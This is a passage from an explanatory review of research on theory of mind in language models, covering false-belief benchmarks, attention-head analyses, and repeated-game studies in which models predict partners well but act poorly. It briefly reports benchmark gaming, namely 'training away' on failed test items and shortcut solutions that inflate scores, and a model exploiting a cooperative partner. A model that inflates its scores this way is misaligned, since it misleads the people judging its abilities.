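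Hu and colleagues describe how what they call "training away" can raise scores without changing the model's computation. A company collects the questions its model gets wrong and trains the model on them. If the model works like a lookup table, it gains some entries but still cannot handle new cases. Outsiders cannot check for this in a closed model that keeps changing, so Hu and colleagues recommend open models, whose versions stay fixed.

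A model can also answer correctly where people tend to make errors. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a test in which models estimate how likely a character is to look in each container. When people know where the object really is, this can pull their estimates towards that place, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias. In every condition, it gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, which is the ideal answer but differs somewhat from how people respond.

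### Does GPT-4o have one model of how minds work?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, without requiring it to be the one humans use. They tested whether it was coherent, carried over to new settings, and worked in both directions.

In the first setting used by Muchovej and colleagues, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit. If he likes apples, dislikes oranges and thinks the box holds only oranges, he should walk to the basket. In most other cases he should choose the box because it is closer. In November 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents and compared its predictions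 with several sets of rules. The set that combined beliefs, desires and effort matched best, and sets that left one of these out matched less well, so GPT-4o's predictions were coherent. However, the test was fairly easy, since the full rules predict "box" 85% of the time.

The second setting has the same logical structure. Jason is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. He has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both, and he likes or dislikes each genre. If GPT-4o used one general model of behaviour, its predictions about the fruit should have closely matched its predictions about the films. The correlation was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When GPT-4o had to infer mental states from Jason's actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two settings (0.78), but its inferences about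 desires hardly correlated at all (0.18).

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o's consistency by having it infer the mental state behind an action, then checking whether it would predict the same action from that mental state. If a model infers that Jason likes romance because he waited for the later film, it should also predict that he would wait if he likes romance. GPT-4o often failed this check, which any causal model should pass, even one that is wrong about people.

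Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind. This seems too strong for the evidence on whether its predictions carry over between settings. Someone could reasonably weigh waiting 90 minutes differently from walking 50 steps. The researchers deliberately did not use people's answers as the standard, so the results do not show how closely people's predictions would match across the two settings. GPT-4o's inconsistency is harder to explain away. The test covered only one model, from May 2024. Newer models do much better on altered stories, which is a reason to repeat the test on them before applying its conclusion to them.

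### Inside the network

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it computes them. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the computation directly in two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They studied attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. The Qwen model has 1,920 heads in 48 layers.

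They used three kinds of material:

- **Beliefs.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, she sees him move it. Where would she go to find it?
- **Photographs.** A photographer takes a picture of the truck either before or after it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Python code.** The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when `a` changes. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

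To find out what a head does, Sahin and colleagues ran the model on two matching prompts and replaced the head's output in one run with its output from the other. They measured the effect as

effect = (L_other − L_correct) after the swap − (L_other − L_correct) before the swap

Here L is the logit, the raw score the model gives a possible answer before it turns scores into probabilities. A positive effect means the swap pushed the model towards the other answer.

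The model relied on two largely separate groups of attention heads. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, registered whether Alice's belief was out of date, and the other, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When Sahin and colleagues took a false-belief story and removed the signal that Alice's belief was out of date, the retrieving heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one.

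Much the same heads did the first job for photographs and code. Across all 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code. Sahin and colleagues also recorded how 22 of these heads behaved differently when something was out of date, and added that difference, or signal, while the model answered questions about beliefs. Compared with a random change of the same size, the signal from belief stories shifted the scores by 20.9 logits towards the other answer, the signal from photographs by 23.2, and the signal from code by 15.6. Adding the signal from beliefs to the other tasks had a weaker effect. On code, it had only 36% of the effect of code's own signal.

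These heads seem to detect that a record no longer matches the world, whether the record is a belief, a photograph or a variable in a few lines of Python. This counts against the idea that the model just remembers how Sally-Anne stories end, since the Python code doesn't tell a story. It also means that a right answer need not depend on anything specific to minds. People seem to differ, because in brain scans a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

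The experiment used only three story templates, each with one change and one belief to track, so it does not show how a model keeps Alice's belief separate from Bob's or handles beliefs about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues also do not rule out that other parts of the network deal only with beliefs.

### What training on the tests teaches

Lu and colleagues compared two ways of training small models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the same questions from stories in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Supervised fine-tuning used the correct answers alone. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote out some reasoning and then an answer. A program gave them 1 point for the right format and 2 for the right answer, and deducted the same amounts for getting these wrong. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

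The Hi-ToM-style training questions stopped at the third order. On new fourth-order questions, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M (for long texts) | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

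GPT-4o, without this training, scored 46.2%. Training a half-billion-parameter model on a few thousand questions is unlikely to have given it a better understanding of people than GPT-4o has. The stories came from the same program that generated much of the training set, and You and colleagues had found that hardly any of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions need four separate steps.

The written reasoning also suggests that the smaller models can answer correctly without tracking beliefs. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model's responses were 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%. It often repeated the answer instead of reasoning. The 7B-1M model, however, did write out who had seen what. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it still reached 77.3% when they removed the conclusion.

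A model can therefore score highly on these benchmarks without spelling out anyone's beliefs. But a model that writes no reasoning may still track beliefs internally, as Qwen2.5-14B seems to do in simple stories, so short responses alone do not prove that it used a shortcut. It is more telling that fine-tuning made the models good at these benchmarks but brought their scores on school mathematics problems close to zero. Reinforcement learning left their mathematics scores unchanged.

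### Can an unfamiliar method be a real ability?

Some of these criticisms assume that a model must solve the task as people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this assumption "mechanistic chauvinism". A network that learns a general procedure for addition can add even if people use a different procedure, whereas a table of memorised sums can't, because it has no answer for a new pair of numbers. Millière and Rathkopf judge a procedure by how general and flexible it is, whether or not it resembles ours.

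By this standard, Sahin and colleagues' finding is mildly encouraging. A mechanism that handles beliefs, photographs and code is more general than a memorised story, and detecting that a record is out of date is a sensible step in working out a false belief. But GPT-4o's failure to carry its predictions over from fruit to films counts against the model, as does its answer about Mark and the cat, which no sound procedure would produce.

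Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating every failure as a missing ability. A model may have the ability but no room to work through the problem, which would explain why Claude did better when it could reason first. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the format a false-belief test requires but still gives the correct completion a higher probability. But if every failure can be explained away like this, no result could show that a model lacks the ability, so anyone who defends a model this way needs to name the obstacle and show that removing it helps. Pi and colleagues' work on transparent containers is a good example.

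### Tracking a belief and using it

Suppose researchers looked inside Priya's assistant and found a general, consistent model of other minds. The assistant would pass the strictest test in this dispute. But it could still fail to use its representation of Tom's beliefs when writing to him about slides, and so not give him the new time.

Conversely, an assistant that kept Tom informed by following a fixed rule, without considering what he knew, might fail all of Ullman's variations.

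Watching a model act instead of questioning it would not settle the dispute about computation either. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that people and models can make identical choices through different processes. In one of their games, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. To find out how players chose, the researchers had to compare their moves with those predicted by several strategies, some of which did not represent the opponent.

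## Why might a model predict others well and still act badly?

A model that can say what a partner will do does not automatically take this into account when it chooses its own move. Researchers usually get the prediction from one prompt and the move from another, and nothing forces the second response to draw on the first. Riemer and colleagues base their case against current benchmarks on this possibility. Their argument has four steps:

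1. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models borrow their methods from tests for people, and they measure prediction: what someone believes, wants or will do.
2. When people take such tests, we assume that they also use their predictions to decide how to act.
3. We cannot assume this about language models.
4. Benchmarks should therefore measure how well a model acts with a partner, separately from how well it predicts that partner.

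The first step fits the benchmarks described so far, which nearly all ask questions about a fixed text. For the third step, Riemer and colleagues point to earlier signs of inconsistency. A model can explain its answer convincingly even when the explanation has little to do with how it reached that answer. On FANToM, Kim and colleagues' test, models often got one question about a fact right and another question about the same fact wrong.

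*Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) had already called for more active tests. It reviewed 21 benchmarks and found only three in which the tested model perceives its surroundings, communicates with others and acts to complete a task. Its reasons mostly concerned the quality of the tests. A simulated world can produce situations unlikely to be in the training text, vary details at random so that shortcuts stop working, and include things that stories leave out, such as where everyone is standing. The paper's own trial run still relied on questions, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reading a written record of characters' moves in a multi-room version of the Sally-Anne task and choosing between answers about what one character believed. Riemer and colleagues add another reason for change: even a flawless test of prediction would not measure how a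 model acts.

### Do people use what they know about others?

Psychologists have evidence on the second step of the argument, which concerns people. In Huemer and colleagues' study of the puppet Heinz, described earlier, some children knew that someone was unaware of a fact but ignored this when predicting where he would go. Adults make similar mistakes.

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, used a communication game now known as the director task. A participant follows instructions from another person, the director, to move objects around a grid of shelves. Before the game, the participant hides an object in a bag, and so knows that the director cannot know what it is. Suppose the hidden object is a roll of sticky tape, and a cassette tape is visible to both of them. When the director asks for the tape, she can only mean the cassette. Participants still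 often took her to mean the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag.

*Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* recounts how Keysar and colleagues gave participants several chances to notice the director's ignorance. Participants hid the object themselves and played the director during practice, and in one version the researchers gave the director a false belief about what was in the bag. None of this made participants better at using her perspective.

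People's errors on the director's task do not seem to come from difficulty working out what the director can see. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, reasoned that if the inference caused the errors, harder inferences should cause more of them. But people made no more errors when they had to judge how an object looked to someone else than when they only had to judge whether that person could see it. *Perspective-taking across cultures* describes how healthy adults easily work out what another person can see, then fail to use it when they interpret what that person says. The psychologist Ian Apperly calls this the difference between having a theory of mind and using it.

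Not everyone accepts this reading of the director task. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares scripted directors with people who chose their own words, and argues that the scripted instructions were uncooperative. A director who knew that something was hidden would normally say something more specific, such as "the cassette", so listeners could reasonably leave it to her to prevent confusion. On this view, the errors come from a sensible expectation about speakers, which is itself theory of mind. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task reliably tests the use of theory of mind. Santiesteban, Shah and colleagues (2014), in *Mentalizing or submentalizing in a communication task?*, tested the idea that people solve it by coding where objects sit on the shelves, without representing what the director sees.

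*Theory of Mind and Prosocial Behavior in Childhood* (Imuta et al., 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children between 2 and 12 years old. Children with higher theory-of-mind scores tended to be kinder and more helpful, but the correlation was only 0.19, so one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other (0.19² ≈ 0.04). This is limited evidence that children fail to use theory of mind, because errors in either measure lower the correlation, and a child may understand that a classmate is upset but not want to help.

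The second step therefore describes what researchers assume more accurately than what people do. This weakens the contrast between people and models, but the conclusion still holds, because psychologists also have a reason to measure action directly. People and models may still differ in degree. The adults in the director task were reacting to a single ambiguous instruction, but an adult who wants to win would almost certainly settle on Paper during a hundred rounds against someone who always chooses Rock.

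### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had already found a model that could predict its partner but did not adapt. One of their games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players simultaneously choose between football and ballet. They score only if they choose the same thing, and each has a favourite. The first number in each cell is GPT-4's score:

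| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4 chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore wrote a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with football, GPT-4's higher-scoring option, and had GPT-4 play ten rounds against it. GPT-4 chose football every time. It earned 5 × 10 = 50 points, but would have earned 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 by matching the program's choices.

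When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it read the same game as an outsider. When they had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 6.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, calls this method social chain-of-thought prompting. It also reports games against people, in which GPT-4 coordinated more successfully when it predicted first, and its partners more often believed they were playing with a human. Without this prompt, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option even when the researchers relabelled the options, paid in dollars or coins instead of points, or presented the game as a cooking competition.

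In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 had to give its choice as a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning first. Millière and Rathkopf warn about this kind of obstacle, and removing it helped. GPT-4 had the information it needed, but used it to choose only when the prediction was already in its context. Newer models that reason before every answer may write out the prediction without a special instruction.

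The same researchers also had GPT-4 play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Both earn 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. When GPT-4's partner defected in the first round and cooperated ever after, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It also defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance what the partner would do. Defecting was the best response to a partner who would cooperate whatever happened, because it earned GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8. This makes the result easy to misread as a failure to notice the partner's goodwill. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperating in round 3, which raised the pair's total but lowered its own score.

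### Scoring predictions and actions separately

Riemer and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a measurement. Suppose a game lasts T rounds. The partner's moves are a₁, …, a_T, and the model's predictions of them are â₁, …, â_T. The literal theory-of-mind loss is

L_literal = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

φ determines what the model predicts, and D measures how far the prediction is from the truth. φ can leave the moves unchanged, so that the model predicts the moves themselves, or convert them into the beliefs, goals or emotions behind them, so that the definition also covers ordinary questions about mental states. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

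The functional theory-of-mind regret is

Δ_functional = (r₁\* − r₁) + … + (r_T\* − r_T)

where r_t is the reward the model earned in round t, and r_t\* is the reward that the best possible policy against this particular partner would have earned. Dividing by T gives the regret per round. In complex tasks nobody knows the best policy, and Riemer and colleagues suggest using the total reward instead.

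A third quantity, Δ_ToM, connects the two. It uses the same formula as the regret but replaces the model's own moves with the best response to each of its predictions, which the researchers calculate from the payoffs. It therefore measures how much reward a player would lose by relying on the model's predictions if it made no other mistakes. If Δ_ToM is high, the predictions are poor. If it is low and Δ_functional is high, the predictions were good enough, but the model did not choose its moves well in response to them.

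Take Rock, Paper, Scissors, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, against a partner who always plays Rock. The best policy is to play Paper and earn 1 point in every round. A player who chooses the three moves equally often earns

⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0

on average, so its regret is 1.0 a round, or 100 points over 100 rounds.

Suppose a player always acts on its predictions and its opponent plays Rock. If the player wrongly predicts Scissors, it plays Rock and ties, scoring 1 point less than it would have with Paper. If it wrongly predicts Paper, it plays Scissors and loses, scoring 2 points less. If the two mistakes are equally common, a wrong prediction loses 1.5 points on average, so a player that predicts 96.8% of the moves correctly would lose 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points a round. Two models with the same accuracy can have different regrets, because one mistake loses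 twice as many points as the other. Riemer and colleagues also point out that prediction accuracy alone can mislead even when a model acts on its predictions.

### A hundred rounds against Rock

In the experiments, the models played Rock, Paper, Scissors, which is competitive; the Battle of the Sexes, which is cooperative; and the Prisoner's Dilemma, which mixes both. A tendency to be kind to opponents could not by itself explain poor results in all three. Each game lasted 100 rounds, ten times as many as in Akata and colleagues' study, to give the play time to settle. The partners were short scripts, some of which made the same move every time while others reacted to the model's previous move.

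For comparison, Riemer and colleagues ran a simple tabular learner, a program that keeps a table of how well each of its moves has worked. It isn't given the payoffs in advance. It starts with high estimates for moves it hasn't tried, so it tries them all and then keeps to the best one. It predicts its partner's moves from a second table, which counts the partner's past moves.

These are the first results for Rock, Paper, Scissors against partners who never changed their move:

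| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

LLaMA-2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, predicted its partner almost as accurately as the tabular learner did, but it did hardly better than a player who chooses at random. It lost about 97 points over the 100 rounds, and its wrong predictions explain about 5 of them.

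The way the researchers obtained the predictions makes this gap look larger than it might otherwise. LLaMA-2 70B is a base model, trained only to continue text. The researchers gave it a record of the earlier rounds that stopped just before the partner's latest move, and took the most likely continuation as its prediction. After dozens of lines in which the other player chose Rock, "Rock" is an easy way to finish the next one, but the ability to continue such a pattern is of little use for winning. The Chat version, which had been trained to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse and perhaps played slightly better, though the margins of error for the two models' play overlap.

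Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when it was asked for the prediction in a question, and to 33.5%, no better than guessing, when it also reasoned step by step before answering. In that last condition, its actual regret was 0.648, lower than the 0.998 it would have had by acting on its predictions. So whether Mixtral predicts well and acts badly depends on how it is asked to predict. Theory-of-mind benchmarks mostly ask questions, so the question format is the fairer comparison with them.

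Mistral Large 2, a stronger model from 2024, nearly closed the gap between predicting and acting in one game but not in another. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it answered 91.1% of the prediction questions correctly, and its regret was 0.181, close to the 0.133 it would have had by acting on its predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, it predicted 93.5% of the moves correctly, but its regret was 1.955 instead of 0.575. One possible reason is that a fixed partner in this game may insist on the option worth less to the model, a situation in which GPT-4 also failed.

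The Prisoner's Dilemma adds little to this comparison when the partner never changes its move. Defecting earns 10 instead of 8 against a partner who always cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 against one who always defects. Since defecting is the best response to both, a player does not need to predict anything. Riemer and colleagues propose a measure of how much a task rewards adapting to one's partner, and this version of the game would score zero on it.

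Partners who react to the model's moves are harder to play against. In one version of Rock, Paper, Scissors, the partner always plays whatever would have beaten the model's last move. A player who notices this can win every round. After playing Paper, for example, it should expect Scissors and play Rock. The tabular learner lost about 0.2 points a round, while LLaMA-3 70B and Mistral Large 2 lost between 0.9 and 1.4 with every prompt tested, which is about as bad as random play or worse. The failure wasn't general, though. In the Battle of the Sexes, against a partner who copied the model's last move, Mistral Large 2 had a regret of only 0.032 after seeing three examples of good reasoning, compared with 0.468 for the tabular learner.

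### What if the model already knows the partner's move?

Riemer and colleagues then told LLaMA-3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, what its partner would do in the coming round. This takes prediction out of the task, and all that remains is to choose the reply that earns the most. The moves had neutral names such as J and F, so the model could not fall back on knowing that paper beats rock. The table gives its regret per round against partners who never changed their move:

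| What LLaMA-3 received | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.444 | 1.391 |
| Payoffs, history and the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 |
| The same, and a request to maximise its points | 0.153 | 0.785 |
| The same request and the partner's next move, but no payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 |
| *Tabular learner, for comparison* | 0.083 | 0.211 |

Knowing the partner's move helped LLaMA-3 in Rock, Paper, Scissors but made almost no difference in the Battle of the Sexes. In both games, LLaMA-3 still did worse than a program that started without knowing the payoffs or the partner.

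A model that predicts another player's move but responds badly is failing to use a prediction, and this problem isn't specific to reasoning about other minds. A model that cannot use "the other player will choose F" would probably do no better with "the coin will land heads". Riemer and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt, which lists up to 99 earlier rounds by the end of the game. Their results only partly support this. When they removed the history but kept the payoffs, regret rose to 1.275 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, which is worse than random play, and to 2.060 in the Battle of the Sexes. Removing the payoffs instead did little harm. LLaMA-3 seems to have repeated replies that had worked before, and to have been poor at working out a winning reply from the rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, it did much better with either the history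 or the payoffs alone than with both, so the amount of information may well have been the problem there.

When the moves had familiar names, LLaMA-3 and Mistral Large 2 often did better in the early rounds but worse in the long run. Background knowledge about a game can help a player at first but later conflict with evidence about the particular opponent. For example, the standard advice for Rock, Paper, Scissors is to mix moves evenly, which works poorly against someone who only plays Rock.

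Riemer and colleagues also tried Akata and colleagues' remedy, giving each model its own predictions before it moved. LLaMA-3's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors fell from 0.444 to 0.256. In the Battle of the Sexes, the result depended on how they obtained the predictions. With predictions taken from unfinished sentences, 89% of which were right, regret rose from 1.391 to 3.437. Giving GPT-4 a correct prediction was enough in a ten-round game, but the remedy does not always work.

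These controls matter for interpreting any test of functional theory of mind, because a model can score low if it predicts wrongly, doesn't consult a correct prediction, or can't turn one into a good move. In later experiments, researchers tell models what their partner *believes* to help separate these causes.

### A reasoning model that played well and predicted badly

All these models are old by now, and one could object that better ones would not have the problem. Riemer and colleagues tested one model trained to reason before answering, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In this test, the moves had their usual names.

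| Game and partner | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret | Tabular learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, same move every time | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Battle of the Sexes, same move every time | 97.2% | 0.233 | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the Sexes, copies the last move | 94.5% | 0.466 | 0.045 | 0.468 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, counters the last move | 38.6% | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.224 |

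The model played about as well as the tabular learner, or better, against partners who never changed their move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it did this while getting more than a third of its predictions wrong, so it cannot have been acting on the predictions it gave the researchers. Riemer and colleagues call this puzzling and wonder whether training a model to reason weakens its ability to predict.

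The good play may have a simpler explanation. A player who repeats whichever move won last time will beat a partner who always plays Rock, without any beliefs about the partner. The tabular learner works in a similar way. Low regret against a fixed partner is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. The reactive partner in the last row is a better test, because repeating a winning move against it loses, and the model failed that test. The model also did badly against a tit-for-tat partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who copies the model's last move. However, the published regret of 4.8 points a round cannot be right if the payoffs are as stated, because even constant defection would give a regret of only about 3.

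The reasoning model's results partly address the objection about old models. In early 2025, one modest reasoning model did not show the best-known version of the gap, in which a model predicts Rock but does not play Paper. Sohail and colleagues also found that GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the game of workers and inspectors. The figures for LLaMA-2 and its contemporaries are therefore a poor guide to how large the gap is in the models people use today.

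The logic does carry over. LLaMA-2 predicted well but played badly, and the distilled DeepSeek model did the reverse, so testing either model on only one ability would have given the wrong idea of the other.

### Is action the right thing to measure?

Some game theorists would accept Riemer and colleagues' experiments but reject their conclusion, because they consider choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often the correct way to play. No opponent can exploit that strategy, and when both players use it the game is at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Riemer and colleagues accept this for a closed system in which every participant is an AI that plays optimally, but answer that most language models deal with people, or with programs that have habits and make mistakes. A strategy that guards against the worst possible partner gives up whatever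 the model could have gained with the actual one. If a partner has played Rock 60 times in a row, a model that still chooses all three moves equally often gives up the wins it would probably get by playing Paper.

Riemer and colleagues concede that people may not always want a model that adapts to them as well as possible. In a negotiation, a model that reads its partner accurately can also exploit them. The researchers favour guardrails for such cases and think the danger makes it more important to measure functional theory of mind, since a test would also show how far a model can take advantage of someone.

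Regret counts only the reward the researchers chose to give the model. In Akata and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 scored best by defecting against a partner who kept cooperating. Low regret is a good sign in an assistant only if the reward includes what happens to the people the assistant deals with.

A second group might say that they need only predictions. An analyst who asks how a rival company will respond to a price cut, for example, wants a forecast and will make the decision herself. Riemer and colleagues agree that literal theory of mind can be enough here, especially when the model has information that the person lacks, but they make two replies. First, how much people let a model do on its own depends on how reliably it acts, which can't be judged from its forecasts. Second, even people who keep the decision for themselves often want a recommendation. The second reply seems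 stronger, because a recommendation requires going from "they will match our price" to "so don't cut it", and LLaMA-3 failed at that kind of step even when it had the partner's move. Priya needs only a correct answer when she asks her assistant whether Tom knows about the new time, but if she asks what to write to him, she is relying on its choice of action, even though she will send the message herself.

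A little reinforcement learning on these games would teach a language model to beat a partner who always plays Rock, as the tabular learner shows, so one could also object that the problem is easy to fix. Riemer and colleagues don't dispute that such training would work, but they reply that companies do not usually retrain a model for each user, because retraining is expensive and can easily damage what the model already knows. The model therefore has to adapt to a new person from the conversation alone, which is the ability they tested.

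Riemer and colleagues call existing benchmarks "broken" in their title. A critic could reply that these benchmarks do test prediction, and that functional theory of mind is a separate thing to measure. They defend the word by arguing that good predictions could persuade someone to let a model act before it is ready, which could be dangerous. Their complaint is therefore about what people infer from the scores. The matrix games support it, but the partners in those games have only habits, not beliefs, and the games leave out written stories, where a model may have to predict what Mary will do from what she knows.

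## In written stories, do models use the beliefs they can name?

Models released up to 2025 often do not use the beliefs they can name. A model may correctly say that a shopper does not know about the mould in a can of crisps, then predict that she will report it. The story is only two sentences long and nobody is playing against the model, so the mistake cannot be due to a long history or a difficult partner. The wording of the questions may explain some of it.

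### Choosing whom to help

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, turned about 500 ToMi stories into an early test of this kind, called Thinking for Doing. In the story where Nina leaves the kitchen and Omar then moves the melon from the crate to the cupboard, the ToMi question is where Nina will look for the melon. Thinking for Doing adds that both characters plan to use the melon soon. The model must then choose whom it would most like to help with information, from a list of the characters and "none of the above". The right answer is Nina, who still thinks the melon is in the crate. Omar has the same plan, so a model can't find the answer just by picking whoever needs the melon.

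The results are from mid-2023:

| Model | ToMi | Thinking for Doing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn (Google) | 87% | 30% |
| PaLM 2 Bison (Google) | 87% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| *Guessing* | 50% | 26% |

People found the new question easy. Twenty raters judged about 80 of the items, and at least 17 raters agreed on each one. The two lowest-scoring models did worse than guessing, so they systematically preferred a wrong answer.

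Zhou and colleagues then gave the models hints. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers told the models the character's belief ("Nina will look in the crate"), and also when they said only that the information concerned an object's location. The location hint doesn't reveal what anyone believes, so a model that improved with it must have worked out the belief itself. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggled to find the relevant inference when no question pointed to it. The location hint also made a vague question clearer, although people had managed without the hint.

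Their remedy is a prompt called Foresee and Reflect. It tells the model to write down what each character will probably do next and what difficulty they may run into, then consider whether it could do something now to help. In the melon story, the model should foresee that Nina will open the crate and find nothing, and conclude that she is the one to tell. The prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 50% to 71%, while a plain instruction to reason step by step made little difference. Accuracy was 53% without the foreseeing part and 60% without the reflecting part. When the researchers planted irrelevant forecasts, accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% GPT-4 scored with no special prompt.

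The same prompt raised GPT-4's score from 31% to 76% on 20 stories about tactless remarks, in which the model chose whom to comfort. But asking what will go wrong for each character comes close to telling the model to look for a mistaken belief, so the model has to do less of the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

Other prompts ask the model to take a character's point of view. SimToM, introduced in *Think Twice*, has the model first list the events that the character knows about and then answer from the character's perspective. When Saxena and colleagues tried a version of it on small open models, it raised the OpenToM score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 42.5% to 48.1% but hardly changed its Hi-ToM score. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B scored slightly lower on both benchmarks. *PICTURE* (2026) keeps the whole story visible and has the model identify the events that the character does *not*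 know about.

### Everyday stories with a hidden fact

Gu and colleagues presented SimpleToM at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They wanted situations closer to daily life than objects moving between containers, so they chose ten in which people commonly lack information, such as buying sealed food, buying second-hand goods or eating in a restaurant without seeing the kitchen. They wrote one example story for each. GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude models then suggested new people and objects and wrote 3,600 stories. The first sentence of each story gives the hidden fact, and in the second sentence someone acts without knowing it. The models also wrote two possible next actions, one for a person who doesn't know the fact and one for a person who does.

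Three crowdworkers checked each story. Only 19 of 100 candidates passed the qualifying test. The workers judged whether the fact was out of the ordinary, whether the person was unlikely to notice it, and whether each action was likely only for someone with the matching knowledge. Gu and colleagues dropped every story in which any worker rejected any part, which left 1,147 stories with three questions each.

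In one story, Emily has a highly venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The questions run roughly as follows:

- Is the neighbour likely to be aware of the snake? (no)
- Will the neighbour offer to help carry the toolbox, or keep away and alert animal control? (offer to help)
- The neighbour offered to help and did not alert animal control. Was that reasonable? (yes)

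GPT-4o correctly answered that the neighbour would not know about the snake. But it predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, which makes sense only if the neighbour does know.

These are the scores of some of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested. Guessing would give 50% on every question.

| Model | Does the person know? | What will they do? | Was that reasonable? |
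|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B (2024) | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.5-preview (February 2025) | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| *Models that reason before answering* | | | |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
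| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

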